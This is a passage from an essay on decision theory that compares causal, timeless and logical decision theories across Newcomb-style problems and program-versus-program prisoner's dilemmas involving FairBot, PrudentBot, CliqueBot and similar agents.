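The seller can still profit with less accurate predictions. If she is right 55% of the time about which box the agent will buy, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The CDT agent still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but on average it loses more than 5 cents. She can also make a guaranteed profit from her original offer. The day before the sale, when she has already made her prediction, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent knows that it would otherwise buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.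 Other people also have a reason to seek out an agent that behaves like this.

TDT agents don't lose in this way in the three-player game, because two of them who cooperate alongside a DefectBot each do better than if both had defected. The same is true, on average, of TDT agents who cooperate without being able to recognise each other. Under CDT, their cooperation counts as giving away payoff, but only because CDT treats the other players' moves as fixed.

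An LDT agent comes closer to a voluntary loss when it refuses a 9-bot's demand. It knowingly gives up 1 unit in that meeting, though the refusal may help later by making 9-bots rarer.

### The contests side by side

We can compare the contests by imagining an empty seat in each that either a TDT agent or an unlinked agent could fill. An unlinked agent, such as a DefectBot or a CDT agent, is one whose move isn't correlated with anyone else's. The table shows what each agent would get from either choice, counting any other moves that would change with its own.

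| Contest | What the others take into account | TDT agent's options | Unlinked agent's options | Whom the seat favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | the choice Omega predicts | one box $1,000,000, both $1,000 | the same | neither |
| Omega simulates a TDT agent | nothing about the visitor | one box $1,000,000, both $1,000 | one box $1,000,000, both $1,001,000 | the unlinked agent |
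| The orphanage | nothing about the finder | leave the money, or take $20 with the orphanage bombed | leave the money, or take $20 | the unlinked agent |
| A pair, opposite a TDT agent that reads code | whether the two moves are linked | cooperate 3, defect 2 | cooperate 0, defect 2 | the TDT agent |
| Three players, beside a TDT agent and a DefectBot | whether the moves are linked | cooperate 3, defect 2 | cooperate 0, defect 2 | the TDT agent |
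| Three players, beside two TDT agents | nothing that changes their move | cooperate 6, defect 2 | cooperate 6, defect 8 | the unlinked agent |
| Three players, beside two CliqueBots | the exact text of the code | cooperate 0, defect 2 | the same | neither, though another CliqueBot gets 6 |
| Hidden among TDT agents | nothing about the individual | cooperate 5, defect 1 | cooperate 5, defect 6 | the unlinked agent |
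| Dividing 10 units with a CDT agent | the number it expects you to name | name 5 and get 5, name 9 and get 9 | the same | neither |

A supporter of LDT can object to every seat that favours the unlinked agent, including the agent hidden among TDT agents and the DefectBot that free-rides on two of them, because the two candidates have different options there. A causal theorist would object to Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box is usually full for people who take only that box and empty for people who take both. The causal theorist would accept the seat among hidden agents as fair, because nobody there can treat anyone differently.

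But the LDT supporter's objection also applies to the seats that favour TDT. A TDT agent seated opposite another TDT agent gets 3 for cooperating, while a CooperateBot in the same seat makes the same move and gets nothing. If we exclude that seat, a population of TDT agents and DefectBots has only the seat opposite a DefectBot, where everyone gets 2 for defecting, so TDT agents would never have outbred DefectBots in pairs.

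The same thing happens with three players. A TDT newcomer has an advantage beside a TDT agent and a DefectBot, and a disadvantage beside two TDT agents, both because TDT agents' moves are correlated. If we exclude both seats, only the seat beside two DefectBots remains, where nobody has an advantage. If we exclude only the seat that hurts TDT, we have chosen the rule to suit the result.

### Whether reading code is a response to behaviour

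A supporter of LDT could answer that reading someone's code to predict what they will do is different from checking whether the code matches your own. A CliqueBot defects if the other program's text has even one extra space, while FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. With orthonormal's payoffs, a program playing FairBot gets 3 if it provably cooperates and 2 if it defects.

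Andrew Critch makes a similar point about bounded FairBots in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). No agent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so FairBot isn't singling out any particular theory. DefectBots do worse than cooperators against it, as they do against TDT agents, but not because of bias against them. This is a good defence of one of TDT's two-player victories.

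It doesn't protect the victory over CooperateBots, because a CooperateBot also gets 3 from FairBot. To do better than that among its own kind, a program has to treat CooperateBots differently from other cooperators. PrudentBot does this by checking how its opponent would behave against DefectBot, so it bases its move on a choice that the opponent doesn't face. Yudkowsky's definition rules out basing a move on such a choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that no theory is safe if an agent can be punished in one problem for what it would rationally do in another.

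One could widen the definition so that an agent's behaviour includes how it would treat other opponents. PrudentBot would then count as a fair opponent, but so would TrollBot. TrollBot rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. A definition that counts PrudentBot's victory over CooperateBot must also count its defeat when TrollBot is the opponent.

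FairBot doesn't respond purely to behaviour either. CupodBot cooperates with a bounded FairBot but gets nothing in return, because FairBot can't find a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Another program that also cooperates, but in a way FairBot can prove, gets 3. The difference comes from how the programs reach their decisions, which a fair contest was supposed to ignore. This may seldom matter if most cooperative programs are easy to understand, but a program as complicated as a large neural network could cooperate every time without FairBot ever cooperating back.

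The distinction between behaviour and code counts against TDT in three-player games. Two TDT agents cooperate with each other whoever the third player is, so they aren't rewarding a DefectBot for its code. Agents who can't recognise anyone can't be doing so either. TDT agents do worse than defectors in both cases. If a contest is fair whenever no player matches code, these losses count, just as TDT's win over DefectBots in two-player games does.

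A group of three can still punish a defector without having matching code. Suppose each program cooperates only if it can prove that both of the others will. Three of these programs cooperate even if different people wrote them, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that works for two FairBots. A player who joins two of them gets 6 children by provably cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the programs protect themselves from free riders as well as CliqueBots do. They also treat TDT agents and CooperateBots alike. But when two of them meet a DefectBot, refusing to cooperate leaves each with one child fewer, so a TDT agent that wants only as many children as possible wouldn't follow their rule.
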